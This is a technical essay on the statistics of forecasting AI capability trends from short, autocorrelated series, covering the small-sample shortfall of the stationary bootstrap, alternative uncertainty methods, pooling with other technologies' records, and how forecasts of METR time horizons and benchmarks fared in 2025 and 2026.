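The interval is for the smoothed level, but forecasting requires an interval for a future value. With the simplest moving average and a weight of 0.3 on the newest value, the estimate for the worked series would lag 1.75 doublings behind the trend. The method also covers a double-smoothed version, which removes the lag for a steady trend. Applied to increments, the simple version would estimate recent growth, but with the same weight its effective sample size would be only about 5.7, even if the increments are independent. The standard error would be 0.21 doublings a quarter, nearly twice the 0.112 for the full sample. The larger error may be acceptable if growth has changed, because the average depends mostly on the last few quarters.

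### When one step is a week or six months

All the block methods measure block length in observations, but AI developers release models at irregular intervals. A block of three models might cover two days or more than a year. If a shared training method improves results for six months, the number of successive models it affects depends on how many are released in that time.

Irregular gaps between data points also make the increments non-stationary, because gains over longer gaps are larger on average and more variable. At one doubling every four months, the expected gain is 0.06 doublings over a week and 1.5 over six months. For a random walk with the scatter of the worked series, the standard deviations of those gains are 0.14 and 0.71 doublings. A bootstrap that treats these increments as interchangeable can put a six-month gain into a one-week gap.

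Dividing each increment by its gap corrects the expected gain but exaggerates measurement error when the gap is short. If one model's measured horizon is half a doubling too high, the growth rate since the previous model will be too high by 6.5 doublings a quarter if the gap is a week, and by 0.25 if it is six months. A simple average of the rates would also give the one-week gap as much weight as the six-month gap.

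Using the best model at the end of each quarter spaces the data points equally, but the release calendar then creates some of the dependence between increments. A one-week delay that pushes a release into the next quarter can produce an increment of zero followed by one twice the usual size, which adds negative autocorrelation. Interpolating linearly between releases adds positive autocorrelation, because it splits a gain of 1.5 doublings over six months into two identical quarterly gains of 0.75.

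Some methods work with the real dates. One is subsampling, which recomputes a statistic on shorter stretches of the original data without joining them. Politis, Romano and Wolf (2001), in *On the Asymptotic Theory of Subsampling*, say that it applies to marked point processes, in which events such as model releases occur at random times and each has a value attached. Each stretch could be a calendar year, with the number of models varying from year to year, but METR's record starts in 2019 and contains fewer than eight non-overlapping stretches of that length.

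Another option is the dependent wild bootstrap, which Xiaofeng Shao proposed in 2010. It keeps each deviation from the trend at its own date and multiplies it by a random number. These numbers are more correlated the closer their dates are, so models released a day apart get almost the same multiplier, while models released a year apart get nearly independent ones. The analyst still has to choose how fast the correlation fades, which is like choosing a block length in calendar time, and the deviations still have to be stationary.

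## The stationary bootstrap with ten to sixty observations

The proofs behind the stationary bootstrap apply as the length of the series goes to infinity. AI progress series usually have ten to sixty observations, and at those lengths positive autocorrelation makes the bootstrap's standard errors too small. With 20 increments and a rho of 0.5, they are about a third too small, and no choice of block length removes the shortfall.

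### Where the shortfall comes from

The resampled series loses some of the dependence where blocks join, but in a long series the analyst can keep this loss small by using longer blocks.

The analyst also has to estimate average growth from the same data, which lowers the measured autocorrelation. Deviations from a sample mean add up to zero, so the square of their sum is also zero. That square expands into the variance plus twice the covariances at every distance, so the measured covariances must add up to minus half the measured variance, even if every true covariance is positive. With 20 increments, a true variance of 1 and a rho of 0.5, the expected covariance falls from 0.5 to 0.34 at one step and from 0.03 to −0.09 at five steps. The measured rho averages about 0.4, or about 0.3 if the analyst subtracts a fitted trend line instead of a mean.

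A short series also contains few separate blocks. Twenty observations make fewer than seven blocks of three, and the estimated variance depends on how much those few happen to differ. Nordman (2009), in *A Note on the Stationary Bootstrap's Variance*, showed that in large samples the estimate has a relative variance of 2ℓ/n, where ℓ is the mean block length. This is the same precision as a variance estimated from n/ℓ independent normal values. For 20 observations and a mean block length of three, the formula gives a relative standard deviation of 55%. Nordman also found that, in large samples, the stationary bootstrap is as precise as a method that uses separate blocks of fixed length.

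### One case worked through

For the variance of an average, nobody needs to run the resampling. Politis and Romano derived the result that infinitely many resamples would give. Multiplied by n, it is

r₀ + 2 Σ wₖrₖ, with wₖ = (1 − k/n)qᵏ + (k/n)qⁿ⁻ᵏ and k running from 1 to n − 1.

Here rₖ is the measured covariance between observations k steps apart, and q is the probability that a block continues, which is 2/3 for a mean block length of three. The second term of wₖ comes from wrapping the series into a circle and is negligible in this case.

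Take n = 20, a true variance of 1 and a rho of 0.5.

1. The true variance of the average, multiplied by n, is 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/20)0.5ᵏ. The sum is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the target is 2.8.
2. Suppose for now that the analyst knows the true mean. At a distance of k there are only 20 − k pairs, but the formula for rₖ divides by 20, so the expected value of rₖ is (1 − k/20)0.5ᵏ.
3. Multiplying this by the weight (1 − k/20)(2/3)ᵏ gives (1 − k/20)²(1/3)ᵏ. The first three terms are 0.301, 0.090 and 0.027, and all of them together come to 0.429.
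4. The expected value of the bootstrap's estimate is therefore 1 + 2 × 0.429 = 1.86, a third below the target.
5. In practice the analyst has to subtract the sample mean. This lowers the expected value by the variance of the average, 2.8/20 = 0.14, multiplied by 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/20)(2/3)ᵏ, which is 4.4. The result is 1.86 − 0.62 = 1.24.

The estimated variance is therefore less than half what it should be. The standard error depends on the square root of the variance, so it is about a third too small.

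The usual large-sample formula accounts for only part of this bias. It puts the bias at −G/ℓ, where G is the sum of the covariances weighted by distance. Here G is 4, so the formula gives 2.8 − 4/3 = 1.47. Nordman states the formula for ℓ²/n close to zero, but here ℓ²/n is 9/20.

A different block length doesn't help. With mean lengths of 2, 4 and 5, the expected value is 1.19, 1.21 and 1.14, so three is about the best choice. At a mean length of 10 it falls to 0.83, slightly less than the 0.86 from resampling single points. Politis and White say an advantage of the stationary bootstrap is that a badly chosen block length does relatively little harm. That holds in this example only because every reasonable length gives nearly the same wrong answer.

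If the true standard deviation of the increments is 0.5 doublings, as in the worked series, the correct standard error of average growth is 0.187 doublings a quarter. The bootstrap would give about 0.125 and the classical formula about 0.106. With observed average growth of 0.75 doublings a quarter, the correct 95% range for the doubling time is 2.7 to 7.8 months, compared with 3.0 to 5.9 months from the bootstrap and 3.1 to 5.5 from the classical formula. The bootstrap therefore corrects very little of the classical formula's error.

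If the variance estimate always equalled 1.24, a nominal 95% range would contain the true growth rate about 81% of the time. But the estimate varies between samples, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 for normal data, which lowers coverage to around 75%. The classical formula would give coverage of just over 70%.

The same calculation works for other lengths and other values of rho. The table uses the best mean block length from the corrected rule, rounded to a whole number.

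| Observations | Standard error too small by, rho 0.3 | Rho 0.5 | Rho 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 46% | 62% |
| 20 | 23% | 33% | 48% |
| 30 | 20% | 28% | 40% |
| 60 | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| 200 | 10% | 12% | 17% |

The error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Going from 20 observations to 200 cuts it by somewhat more than half, and collecting the additional 180 quarterly observations would take 45 years.

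These figures also assume that the analyst knows the best block length. With 20 observations, Politis and White's default threshold is high enough that the analyst may end up resampling single points instead of blocks.

### What simulations have found

Simulations can test whole intervals, including the effect of choosing the block length from the data, but most have used longer series than AI forecasters have. Saks reports that Politis and Romano tested their method on series of at least 64 observations, and that tests of the automatic block rule also used at least 64. He cites his own research notes for both statements, so the figure is his reading of the two papers. Patton and colleagues later ran simulations of the corrected rule that included series of 200 observations.

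In *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, Ledoit and Wolf (2008) tested whether two investment strategies have different Sharpe ratios. For each of six types of data, they ran 5,000 simulations of 120 months of returns for two strategies whose true ratios were equal. A correct test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of the simulations. The table gives the actual percentages for three of the six types.

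| Method | Independent normal returns | Normal shocks, autocorrelation 0.2 | Heavy-tailed shocks, autocorrelation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for independent normal returns | 5.0 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| Standard error corrected for autocorrelation | 5.3 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| The same, after first fitting a simple autocorrelation model | 5.4 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 4.9 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Studentized block bootstrap | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

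The method in the last row draws blocks of one fixed length from data arranged in a circle, so it is not the stationary bootstrap. It is also studentized, meaning it divides the error in each resample by a standard error computed from that resample. If the standard errors are unreliable, these ratios vary widely, which widens the interval. Ledoit and Wolf use the stationary bootstrap only to choose the block length, by resampling the residuals of a fitted model.

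They also compared two real hedge funds over 120 months, one of which had a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.435. The formula for independent returns gave a p-value of 1.0%, which would normally count as strong evidence of a difference. The studentized block bootstrap gave 29.4%.

This is good evidence that block methods can work, but the conditions were easy. A series of 120 observations with a rho of 0.2 has an effective sample size of about 80, compared with 6.7 for 20 observations with a rho of 0.5. Studentizing is also difficult with 20 observations, because the standard error for each resample would have to be estimated from six blocks of three.

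Romano and Wolf (2002) also recommend the studentized block bootstrap for regressions on time series, where confidence intervals tend to contain the true value too rarely, especially with noticeable dependence and small to moderate samples. They add that symmetric intervals, which extend equally far to either side of the estimate, have better coverage than intervals that cut off the same share of resamples at each end. The simplest bootstrap interval, the middle 95% of the resamples, is of the second kind.

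In the most recent comparison, Nagler and colleagues (2026) generated 150 series of 3,500 observations for each setting, with an autocorrelation of 0.3 or 0.6. Some series were stationary, others had a trend with seasonal swings, and others had a trend with random permanent jumps. The methods had to produce a band with a 90% probability of containing the smoothed level at every date in the test period at once, which is stricter than requiring coverage at a single date.

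Methods that assume independence fell far short of 90% coverage. A circular block bootstrap reached it only when the moving average had a large effective sample size, which Nagler and colleagues attribute to its lack of a correction for small samples. Their own method corrects for small effective samples by drawing the random multipliers from a distribution with heavier tails. Its coverage was still slightly too low at an autocorrelation of 0.6 with small effective samples, and too high at 0.3. They advise using a larger effective sample, or treating the bands with caution, when dependence lasts long relative to the smoothing window.

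With 150 series per setting, a measured coverage of 90% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little. The block bootstrap's failure in small effective samples is more informative, since it also appeared in tests with breaks and more complicated dependence. In that study, a small effective sample meant a short smoothing window moving along a series of thousands of observations. An AI forecaster faces a harder problem, since they may have only 20 observations in total.

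### The simulation in The Validation Crisis

Saks needed the stationary bootstrap to replace the iid variance in his deflated Sharpe ratio, so he ran his own simulation. He set the criteria in advance in a plan dated 19 May 2026. The simulation looked for a critical sample size, the smallest number of observations that gives an acceptable variance estimate. If that size was 30 or fewer at every level of autocorrelation tested, he would upgrade the method's label from "speculative" to "evidenced". If it was above 60, he would have to redesign the method.

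The first version failed, which led to a redesign. Saks then chose block lengths with the corrected Politis and White rule and judged the result by its relative bias and mean squared error. The critical sizes were 20 observations at a rho of 0.3, 50 at 0.5, and more than 60 at 0.7. Only the size at 0.3 meets his criterion, so the method and the deflated Sharpe ratios that depend on it are still labelled speculative.

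Saks attributes the failure to the lack of information in short samples, not to a defect in the method, because the bootstrap's variance estimate was too low by a margin that steadily shrank as the samples grew. The exact formula supports this explanation. However, a forecaster with 20 observations would still need many more years of data before the method became reliable.

The chapter gives the three critical sizes but not the amount of error that counts as acceptable, and it refers to files in the author's own project for details. No independent replication seems to have been published, but anyone can compare the results with Politis and Romano's formula, which gives the expected shortfall without simulation.

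| Rho | Observations | Expected shortfall in the variance | Saks's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 41% | Acceptable |
| 0.5 | 30 | 48% | Not acceptable |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40% | Acceptable |
| 0.7 | 60 | 50% | Not acceptable |

The pattern fits a rule that accepts a variance about 41% too low and rejects one 48% too low. This makes the critical sizes believable, although the actual rule may have differed, because Saks also considered the mean squared error and estimated the block length from each sample. If this inference is right, "acceptable" is generous, because a variance 41% too low makes the standard error 23% too small, and a nominal 95% range would then contain the true value at most about 87% of the time.

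### How long the AI series are

By these standards, almost all the series that forecasters use are too short.

| Series | Observations | Reaches Saks's critical size? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in METR's original trend | 12 | No |
| METR's public data in May 2026, all models | 26 | Only at rho 0.3 |
| Quarterly increments in METR's record, from March 2019 to September 2026 | 30 | Only at rho 0.3 |
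| Quarterly increments since the end of 2022 | 15 | No |
| Quarterly increments since the first reasoning models, September 2024 | 8 | No |
| Large-scale models in the 2022 study of training compute | 16 | No |

The longest of these series, with 30 quarterly increments, also includes the acceleration of 2024, so the increments probably don't come from one stationary process. Keeping only the data since then makes the series more uniform but leaves too few observations to resample.

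Larger datasets exist, such as the 179 models behind the original ECI and the 231 language models in the 2024 study of algorithmic efficiency. They contain many models from the same few years, and often several from one paper or developer. Resampling them in blocks of three models would mostly preserve dependence between models released within weeks of each other and lose any dependence that lasts for several quarters.

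Measuring more often also does little to increase the effective sample size. If quarterly growth has a rho of 0.5, monthly growth over the same five years would have a rho of roughly 0.79. The number of observations would rise from 20 to 60, but the effective sample size would rise only from 6.7 to 6.9. Sixty observations is more than Saks's critical size of 50, but that size applies to a rho of 0.5, not 0.79.

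### What the method can justify

The stationary bootstrap is most useful when increments are weakly dependent and the underlying growth rate is constant. Even then, with 20 to 30 increments and a rho of up to about 0.3, its standard error is about a fifth to a quarter too small, so the resulting range is best treated as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

A bootstrap range that is clearly wider than the classical one suggests that neighbouring increments are correlated. If the two ranges are similar, the increments may be independent, or the series may be too short to reveal the dependence.

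| Use | Justified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate error of average growth within one regime, under weak dependence | Yes, as a minimum | Blocks preserve part of the short-range dependence |
| Error of average growth under strong dependence | No, with 60 or fewer observations | At a rho of 0.7, the standard error is 29% too small with 60 observations and 48% too small with 20 |
| Showing that increments are independent | No | Estimating the mean hides positive autocorrelation |
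| Choosing between a fixed trend and a random walk | No | The analyst has already chosen by removing a trend or taking differences |
| Dating a break | No | Resampling mixes increments from before and after it |
| Describing a regime that has not yet occurred | No | Every resample consists of increments already in the data |
| Correcting for the number of forecasts tried | No | The data contain no record of rejected forecasts |

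## Other methods for short series and tests against later data

When a series is too short for the stationary bootstrap, forecasters can instead make an assumption about the dependence between data points, consider a list of possible trends, or use the records of other technologies. These methods mostly give wider ranges, and forecasters can check whether the ranges are wide enough only by comparing them with later data.

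### Standard errors with small-sample critical values

Whitney Newey and Kenneth West proposed the usual correction for autocorrelation in 1987. It estimates the long-run variance by adding up the measured covariances rₖ of the increments, with less weight on longer distances and none from a cutoff S onwards:

r₀ + 2 Σ (1 − k/S)rₖ, with k running from 1 to S − 1.

A common textbook rule sets S to 0.75 times the cube root of the number of observations. For 20 increments, S is about 2 and the estimate is r₀ + r₁. With a rho of 0.5 and a true variance of 1, the estimate's expected value is about 1.2, compared with a target of 2.8. The stationary bootstrap did no worse, at 1.24.

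In 2018 Eben Lazarus, Daniel Lewis, James Stock and Mark Watson recommended accepting a noisier variance estimate in exchange for less bias, then allowing for the noise with a larger critical value. One version of their method measures how strongly the increments xₜ follow a few slow cosine waves:

Λⱼ = √(2/n) Σ xₜ cos(πj(t − ½)/n).

The first wave makes half a cycle over the record, the second a full cycle, and the third one and a half. The average of the squared Λⱼ estimates the long-run variance. Their rule for the number of waves, 0.4n^(2/3), gives about three for 20 increments. An average of only three squares is imprecise, so the critical value comes from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and is 3.18 instead of the normal distribution's 1.96.

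With a rho of 0.5, the expected variance is 2.2, so the standard error is only about 11% too small. Because the critical value is also larger, a nominal 95% range should contain the true growth rate about 93% of the time, compared with around 75% for the bootstrap. At a rho of 0.7, the range should still contain it about 90% of the time.

The drawback is a wide range. If the increments of the worked series are independent, the range for growth typically runs from 0.39 to 1.11 doublings a quarter, or a doubling time of 2.7 to 7.6 months. With a rho of 0.5, it runs from 0.22 to 1.28 doublings a quarter, or a doubling time of 2.3 to almost 14 months.

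The method assumes that average growth is constant and that dependence fades well within the record. A break violates the first condition, but the slow waves capture some of it. When growth in the worked series doubles halfway through, the range is about 0.21 to 1.29. This includes both true rates, 0.5 and 1.0, which the classical range excluded, but it is still centred on their average. Lazarus and colleagues had macroeconomic series of around 200 observations in mind, far more than the 20 here.

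### Models of shocks and measurement errors

An autoregressive model specifies the dependence in an equation. In the simplest version, this quarter's growth departs from the average by rho times last quarter's departure, plus a new shock. The analyst estimates the average, rho and the size of the shocks, and rho determines the correlation between quarters any distance apart. If correlation fades geometrically with distance, this method uses the data efficiently. But an estimate of rho from 20 increments is imprecise and usually too low, so a range that treats it as exact will be too narrow.

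A state-space model separates an AI model's true level from its measured level. The true level rises by an average step plus a permanent shock, and the measured level adds a temporary error. Each time a result arrives, the Kalman filter compares it with the prediction and divides the difference between the permanent shock and the temporary error. The results don't have to be evenly spaced in time, because the expected growth and the variance of the shocks can both increase with the gap since the last result.

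METR's published intervals imply measurement errors of about 0.5 doublings, but an analyst can't simply put that number into the model because the errors are correlated, as METR (2026) noted in January. If they were independent, they alone would give the increments a variance of 0.5, twice the total variance in the worked series.

If the correlation is 0.8, the illustrative value used earlier, measurement error accounts for 0.10 of the variance of 0.25 and real shocks account for 0.15. The filter then counts 79% of each surprise as a real change in level, and the three-year range for the worked series extends a factor of about 11 either way, down from 20 for a pure random walk. The narrower range depends on the correlation, which METR doesn't publish. If average growth can also drift, the model needs another variance, which the analyst will probably have to assume too.

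### Long-run forecasts from slow components

Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson addressed a similar problem in 2016, when they developed a method for predicting a range for average economic growth over the coming decades. Even a long quarterly record contains little information about changes that take decades. Their method keeps a few cosine sums like the ones above and discards faster movements in the data. It then assumes a family of models for how the slow components relate to future average growth, including models in which growth fluctuates around a fixed mean and models in which the mean itself wanders. The predicted range is meant to be reliable across the family.

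For a fixed mean, the range for average growth over the next h quarters is the past average plus or minus

t · √(V(1/n + 1/h)),

where V is the long-run variance estimated from the slow components and t is the Student critical value. With 20 independent increments, three components and h = 12, the worked series gets a margin of about 0.58 doublings a quarter, or 7 doublings over three years. The central forecast is 9 doublings, so the horizon could grow by a factor of anywhere from 4 to about 64,000. A wandering mean would widen this further.

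This range is too wide for planning, but it shows how much assuming independent shocks narrows the random walk's range, which is a factor of 20 either way. Müller and Watson used about a dozen slow components of postwar data, which lowers the critical value to 2.18, but five years of AI progress data contain fewer than a dozen.

### Averaging over trend shapes

A Bayesian analyst who is unsure which of several curves to use can combine their forecasts. The analyst assigns each curve a prior weight, multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under that curve, and rescales the results to sum to one. The combined forecast is a mixture of the individual forecasts with these updated weights. Its variance is the weighted average of the individual forecasts' variances plus the weighted variance of their means.

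In the reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the linear and quadratic curves reach a 125-year horizon 31 months apart. An equally weighted mixture of the two has a standard deviation of about 18 months, compared with roughly 7 and 11 months for the separate curves. Nearly three-quarters of the mixture's variance comes from the gap between the curves.

The weights need to be chosen carefully when the data barely distinguish between the curves. One common method weights each curve by the exponential of its predictive score. In the reanalysis, this would turn a gap of about 6 points, which is too small to justify choosing one curve over another, into odds of about 400 to 1. Equal weights would give a quarter of the probability to the saturating curve, which almost never reaches a one-month horizon. That alone would add nearly 25 percentage points to the forecast probability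 of never reaching that horizon, simply because the list has four curves.

Stacking, another way to set the weights, picks the mixture that best predicts left-out data. In a comment on the reanalysis, Korenblit added a line with a bend. The bend fell in early 2024, the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14, and stacking gave the bent line 64% of the weight against a straight one. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win". The 64% is a share in a mixture, not the probability that a break happened.

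Leaving a curve off the list gives it a weight of zero, whatever the reason. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. An exponential trend fits its data slightly better (R² of 0.87) than a hyperbolic one (R² of 0.82), in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date. Part of the paper's case for the exponential is that the hyperbolic fit is unstable. Small changes in the resampled data move the date of infinite growth a long way. That is a sensible reason not to make the hyperbolic curve the main result, but the instability also reflects uncertainty about the future, which an interval based on the exponential alone omits.

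### Pooling 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond supplemented each short series with information from other technologies. They had 66 series, about as short as those in AI, covering products as different as transistors, solar panels, polyethylene and beer. They kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen significantly. In their model, each technology has its own average rate of improvement and its own scatter K, the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost. All technologies share one value of θ, the carry-over of shocks from one year to the next.

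They estimated θ by forecasting from past dates:

1. Take six consecutive yearly costs of one technology, which give five yearly changes.
2. Use the average change as the growth rate and the standard deviation of the changes as an estimate of K.
3. Extend the growth rate to every later year with a known cost, up to 20 years ahead.
4. Divide each forecast error by the estimated K, so that steady and erratic technologies become comparable.
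5. Move the starting date forward by one year and repeat.

This produced 6,391 forecasts. If shocks are independent, the expected squared error after dividing by K is

[(m − 1)/(m − 3)] · (τ + τ²/m),

with m = 5 past changes and τ counted in years. The second bracket is the same as in the earlier forecast for a random walk, and the fraction, which equals 2, allows for the error in K. The result is 2.4 for one year ahead, 20 for five years, 60 for ten and 200 for twenty. A typical error therefore grows from about 1.5 times the yearly scatter to 14 times.

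The real errors grew with the horizon in much the same way, but their squares were about twice as large as this formula predicts. A θ of 0.63 removed this difference at almost every horizon. To test this value, Farmer and Lafond simulated 10,000 versions of their dataset and forecasts. With a θ of 0.63, between 16% and 21% of these versions deviated more from the predicted distribution of errors than the real data did, depending on the measure of deviation, so the value is acceptable. With a θ of 0.25, the share was about 1% or less.

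The 0.25 is also an estimate from their data. They averaged the θ fitted to each technology separately, after excluding eight technologies with implausible values. Some of this correlation may come from the way the costs were recorded. Many of the yearly figures are averages over a year, and averaging a pure random walk this way produces a θ of about 0.27. The extra correlation needed to match the forecast errors could then reflect changes in growth rates, which occurred in the data but aren't in the model. METR's time horizons aren't yearly averages, so a forecaster who uses 0.63 for AI may be including correlation that came from how the technology costs were recorded.

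When Farmer and Lafond increased m from 4 to 16, forecast errors shrank about as much as they would if each technology's growth rate were constant. If growth rates had changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse. At long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, but the difference wasn't significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.

### Whether AI belongs with the other 53

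Pooling data across technologies gives AI forecasters a record of how wrong simple extrapolation has been over long periods, which AI data alone can't provide. The historical errors already include the effects of past breaks, so forecasters don't have to date or model them. The dataset also contains transistors, memory chips and hard drives, which improved quickly for decades and are closely related to the hardware behind AI. A forecaster who rejects the comparison still needs another source for the noise parameter.

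There are several reasons to doubt the comparison. A time horizon isn't a cost, and Nguyen and Fithian showed that equal multiples of it aren't equal steps in difficulty. Spending on training has grown several-fold a year, which can't continue for as long as transistor improvements did. AI systems may also speed up AI research, whereas cheaper polyethylene doesn't help researchers find better ways to make it. Farmer and Lafond also kept only technologies that improved significantly over the whole record, which removed some of the cases in which progress stalled.

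AI progress is also faster than anything in the sample. In natural logarithms, the worked series grows by 2.1 a year, while DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies, improved by 0.84. Faster technologies were more erratic, and Farmer and Lafond fitted both a straight line and a power law to this relationship. Extending these fits to the worked series gives a yearly scatter of 2.3 and 1.2 doublings respectively, compared with its actual scatter of 1.0. The two extrapolations differ by almost a factor of two because no technology in the sample is close to AI's speed.

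The comparison seems more useful for setting the width of a forecast range than its centre. The history of solar panels doesn't show how fast AI will improve, but a forecaster whose AI range is much narrower than the historical errors suggest ought to explain why AI should be the more predictable technology. The 0.63 describes yearly steps, so it can't be used in a formula for quarters without adjustment.

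| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Assumption that replaces the missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust standard error with small-sample critical value | Increments, reduced to a few slow cosine sums | Range for average growth | Average growth is constant and dependence fades well within the record |
| Autoregressive model | Evenly spaced increments | Ranges for average growth and future levels | Correlation follows the chosen equation |
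| State-space model | Dated levels and the size of their measurement errors | Range for the current or a future level | The analyst knows how errors are correlated and which shocks last |
| Müller and Watson's method | Slow components only | Range for average growth over a long future period | Past and future slow movements belong to one family of models |
| Bayesian averaging | Data, a list of curves and prior weights | Weighted mixture of forecasts | The true path resembles a curve on the list |
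| Farmer and Lafond's method | Growth and scatter of the series, and past errors for 53 technologies | Range for a future level | AI's shocks behave like those of other technologies |

### How many tests a record contains

In a test against later data, researchers withhold the end of a record, forecast it from the earlier part, and compare the forecast with the withheld data. Nguyen and Fithian withheld some of the tasks instead. A good score on those tasks means that the curves describe existing models well, but it doesn't test a forecast of the next model.

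A long forecast uses up a record quickly. Suppose a record covers ten years and an analyst tests three-year forecasts from every possible starting year. Eight windows fit, but neighbouring windows share two of their three years of shocks. If the shocks are independent, the errors of neighbouring forecasts have a correlation of 2/3, and those of forecasts made two years apart have a correlation of 1/3. The earlier formula for the variance of an average gives a factor of

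1 + 2(7/8 × 2/3 + 6/8 × 1/3) = 2.67.

The eight tests are therefore worth 8/2.67 = 3 independent ones. Starting a forecast every month produces 85 tests, which are worth about 2.7.

Three tests are too few to show whether 95% ranges have 95% coverage. If they do, all three ranges will contain the outcome 86% of the time, but three ranges with 70% coverage will also do so about a third of the time. Forecasters need earlier data to fit a trend before the first test. METR's record starts in 2019, so fitting a trend to its first four years leaves room for one three-year test.

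Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with their overlapping forecasts. They compared the real dataset with artificial ones that contain the same overlaps, so they didn't treat thousands of related errors as independent. This works because their records come from 53 technologies, whereas AI has only one frontier.

### Forecasts scored in 2025 and 2026

The most systematic test of methods on AI benchmarks is in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups and predicted each later group with methods fitted to all the earlier ones. The best method used release date to predict a general capability score, then used that score to predict the benchmark, with a typical error of 8.2 percentage points for frontier models. Predicting the benchmark directly from the date gave an error of 12.5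 points. Of the methods that started from training compute, the best had an error of 10.5 points and the worst 19.7. There were only three test periods, with few frontier models in each, so the ranking is less certain than such precise figures make it look. Pimpale and colleagues partly acknowledge this by calling the errors noisy.

They also forecast that the best systems would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. Respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey by AI Digest expected 88% by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 81%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Both forecasts were somewhat too high, but METR's time horizon grew much faster that year than its long-run trend. A forecaster could therefore have been too optimistic or too pessimistic about 2025, depending on the measure.

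Survey forecasts of 2025 AI progress did fairly well overall. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises the combined forecast as about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. But results on different benchmarks in the same year aren't independent, so the benchmark questions are closer to one test of the forecasters than to several.

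The AI Futures Project's result shows why forecasters should archive their code along with their graphs. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory the group had published, because the published graph contained an error. The group disclosed both numbers, but a less careful forecaster could have reported only the 1.04.

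*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tests how well 19 models' scores on older test questions predict the same models' scores on newer ones. Using only the latest year reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all past years. With monthly data, every time-series method tested improved on repeating the latest score. Recent data were better because the test material keeps changing, so this is evidence of non-stationarity in benchmarks. Because the set of models was fixed, the study doesn't test AI progress itself or show which method best predicts new models.

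A curve can also fit its data well and fail soon afterwards. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models up to November 2025. The curve matched them more closely than METR's exponential did, and its inflection point was in June 2025, which suggested that growth was already slowing. But the fit minimised errors in hours instead of log hours, so a few recent models dominated it.

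An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best horizon METR had measured by June 2025 was about two hours, so this curve should level off at around four. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the same month as the paper, and even the lower end of the interval for its horizon is above five hours. Ge and colleagues presented the curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. The Opus 4.6 result is less of a problem for their second model, in which gains from reasoning training reach their own inflection point in June 2026.

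Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, that the field lacks both resolved forecasts for calibration and independent validation of influential models. More results will help, but a break in the data can change which method is most accurate. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that forecasts based on individual British prices were less accurate than a simple benchmark at every horizon before 2020 and more accurate at nearly every horizon afterwards. They had 29 years of monthly data. An AI forecaster who picks the method that was most accurate over the last two years has far less reason to expect it to remain so.

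### The time-horizon forecast for February 2026

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 60 minutes. That March, Kwa and colleagues published a long-run trend with a doubling time of about seven months, or 1.7 doublings a year. The trend implied a horizon of about 3.3 hours in February 2026. METR reported 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 3.7, or about 1.9 doublings.

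METR changed its task suite and its method during that year. The new suite made little difference to the starting point, which was 59 minutes on the old tasks. It raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 4 hours and 49 minutes to 5 hours and 20 minutes, or 0.15 doublings. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction of March 2026. Other choices affect the size of the miss more. The miss is 1.1 doublings on private tasks alone, and it falls to 0.7 with METR's rough adjustment for noise in the human times. The published interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with a miss of 0.7 to 4.3 doublings. The trend was almost certainly too slow for that year, but the size of the miss is uncertain.

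A miss of 1.9 doublings is more surprising under some models of progress than others. The first two rows of the table use the scatter of the worked series, and the third uses the yearly scatter that Farmer and Lafond's two fitted curves imply for a technology with a seven-month doubling time.

| Model of progress | Standard error of a one-year forecast, in doublings | Size of the miss, in standard errors |
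|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend | 0.57 | 3.3 |
| Random walk with independent shocks | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Farmer and Lafond's model with a θ of 0.63 | 0.9 to 1.4 | 1.3 to 2.1 |

A forecaster who believed in a fixed trend should abandon that belief, or at least accept that the trend's slope has changed. Under the other two models, progress that year was unusually fast but not extraordinary.

Checking the forecast at an earlier date adds little evidence. When Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, the seven-month trend implied 2.4 hours, which was already 1.1 doublings too low. The two misses share nine months of progress and most of their tasks, so counting them as two failures would exaggerate the evidence.

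A faster trend would have done better. In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about three months using only models from 2024, but judged it not robust enough to extrapolate. It would have predicted 16 hours, only 0.4 doublings too high. Their caution was still reasonable given how few models they had. When there are several trends, the success of one is weak evidence for it, especially if the analyst picks it out afterwards.

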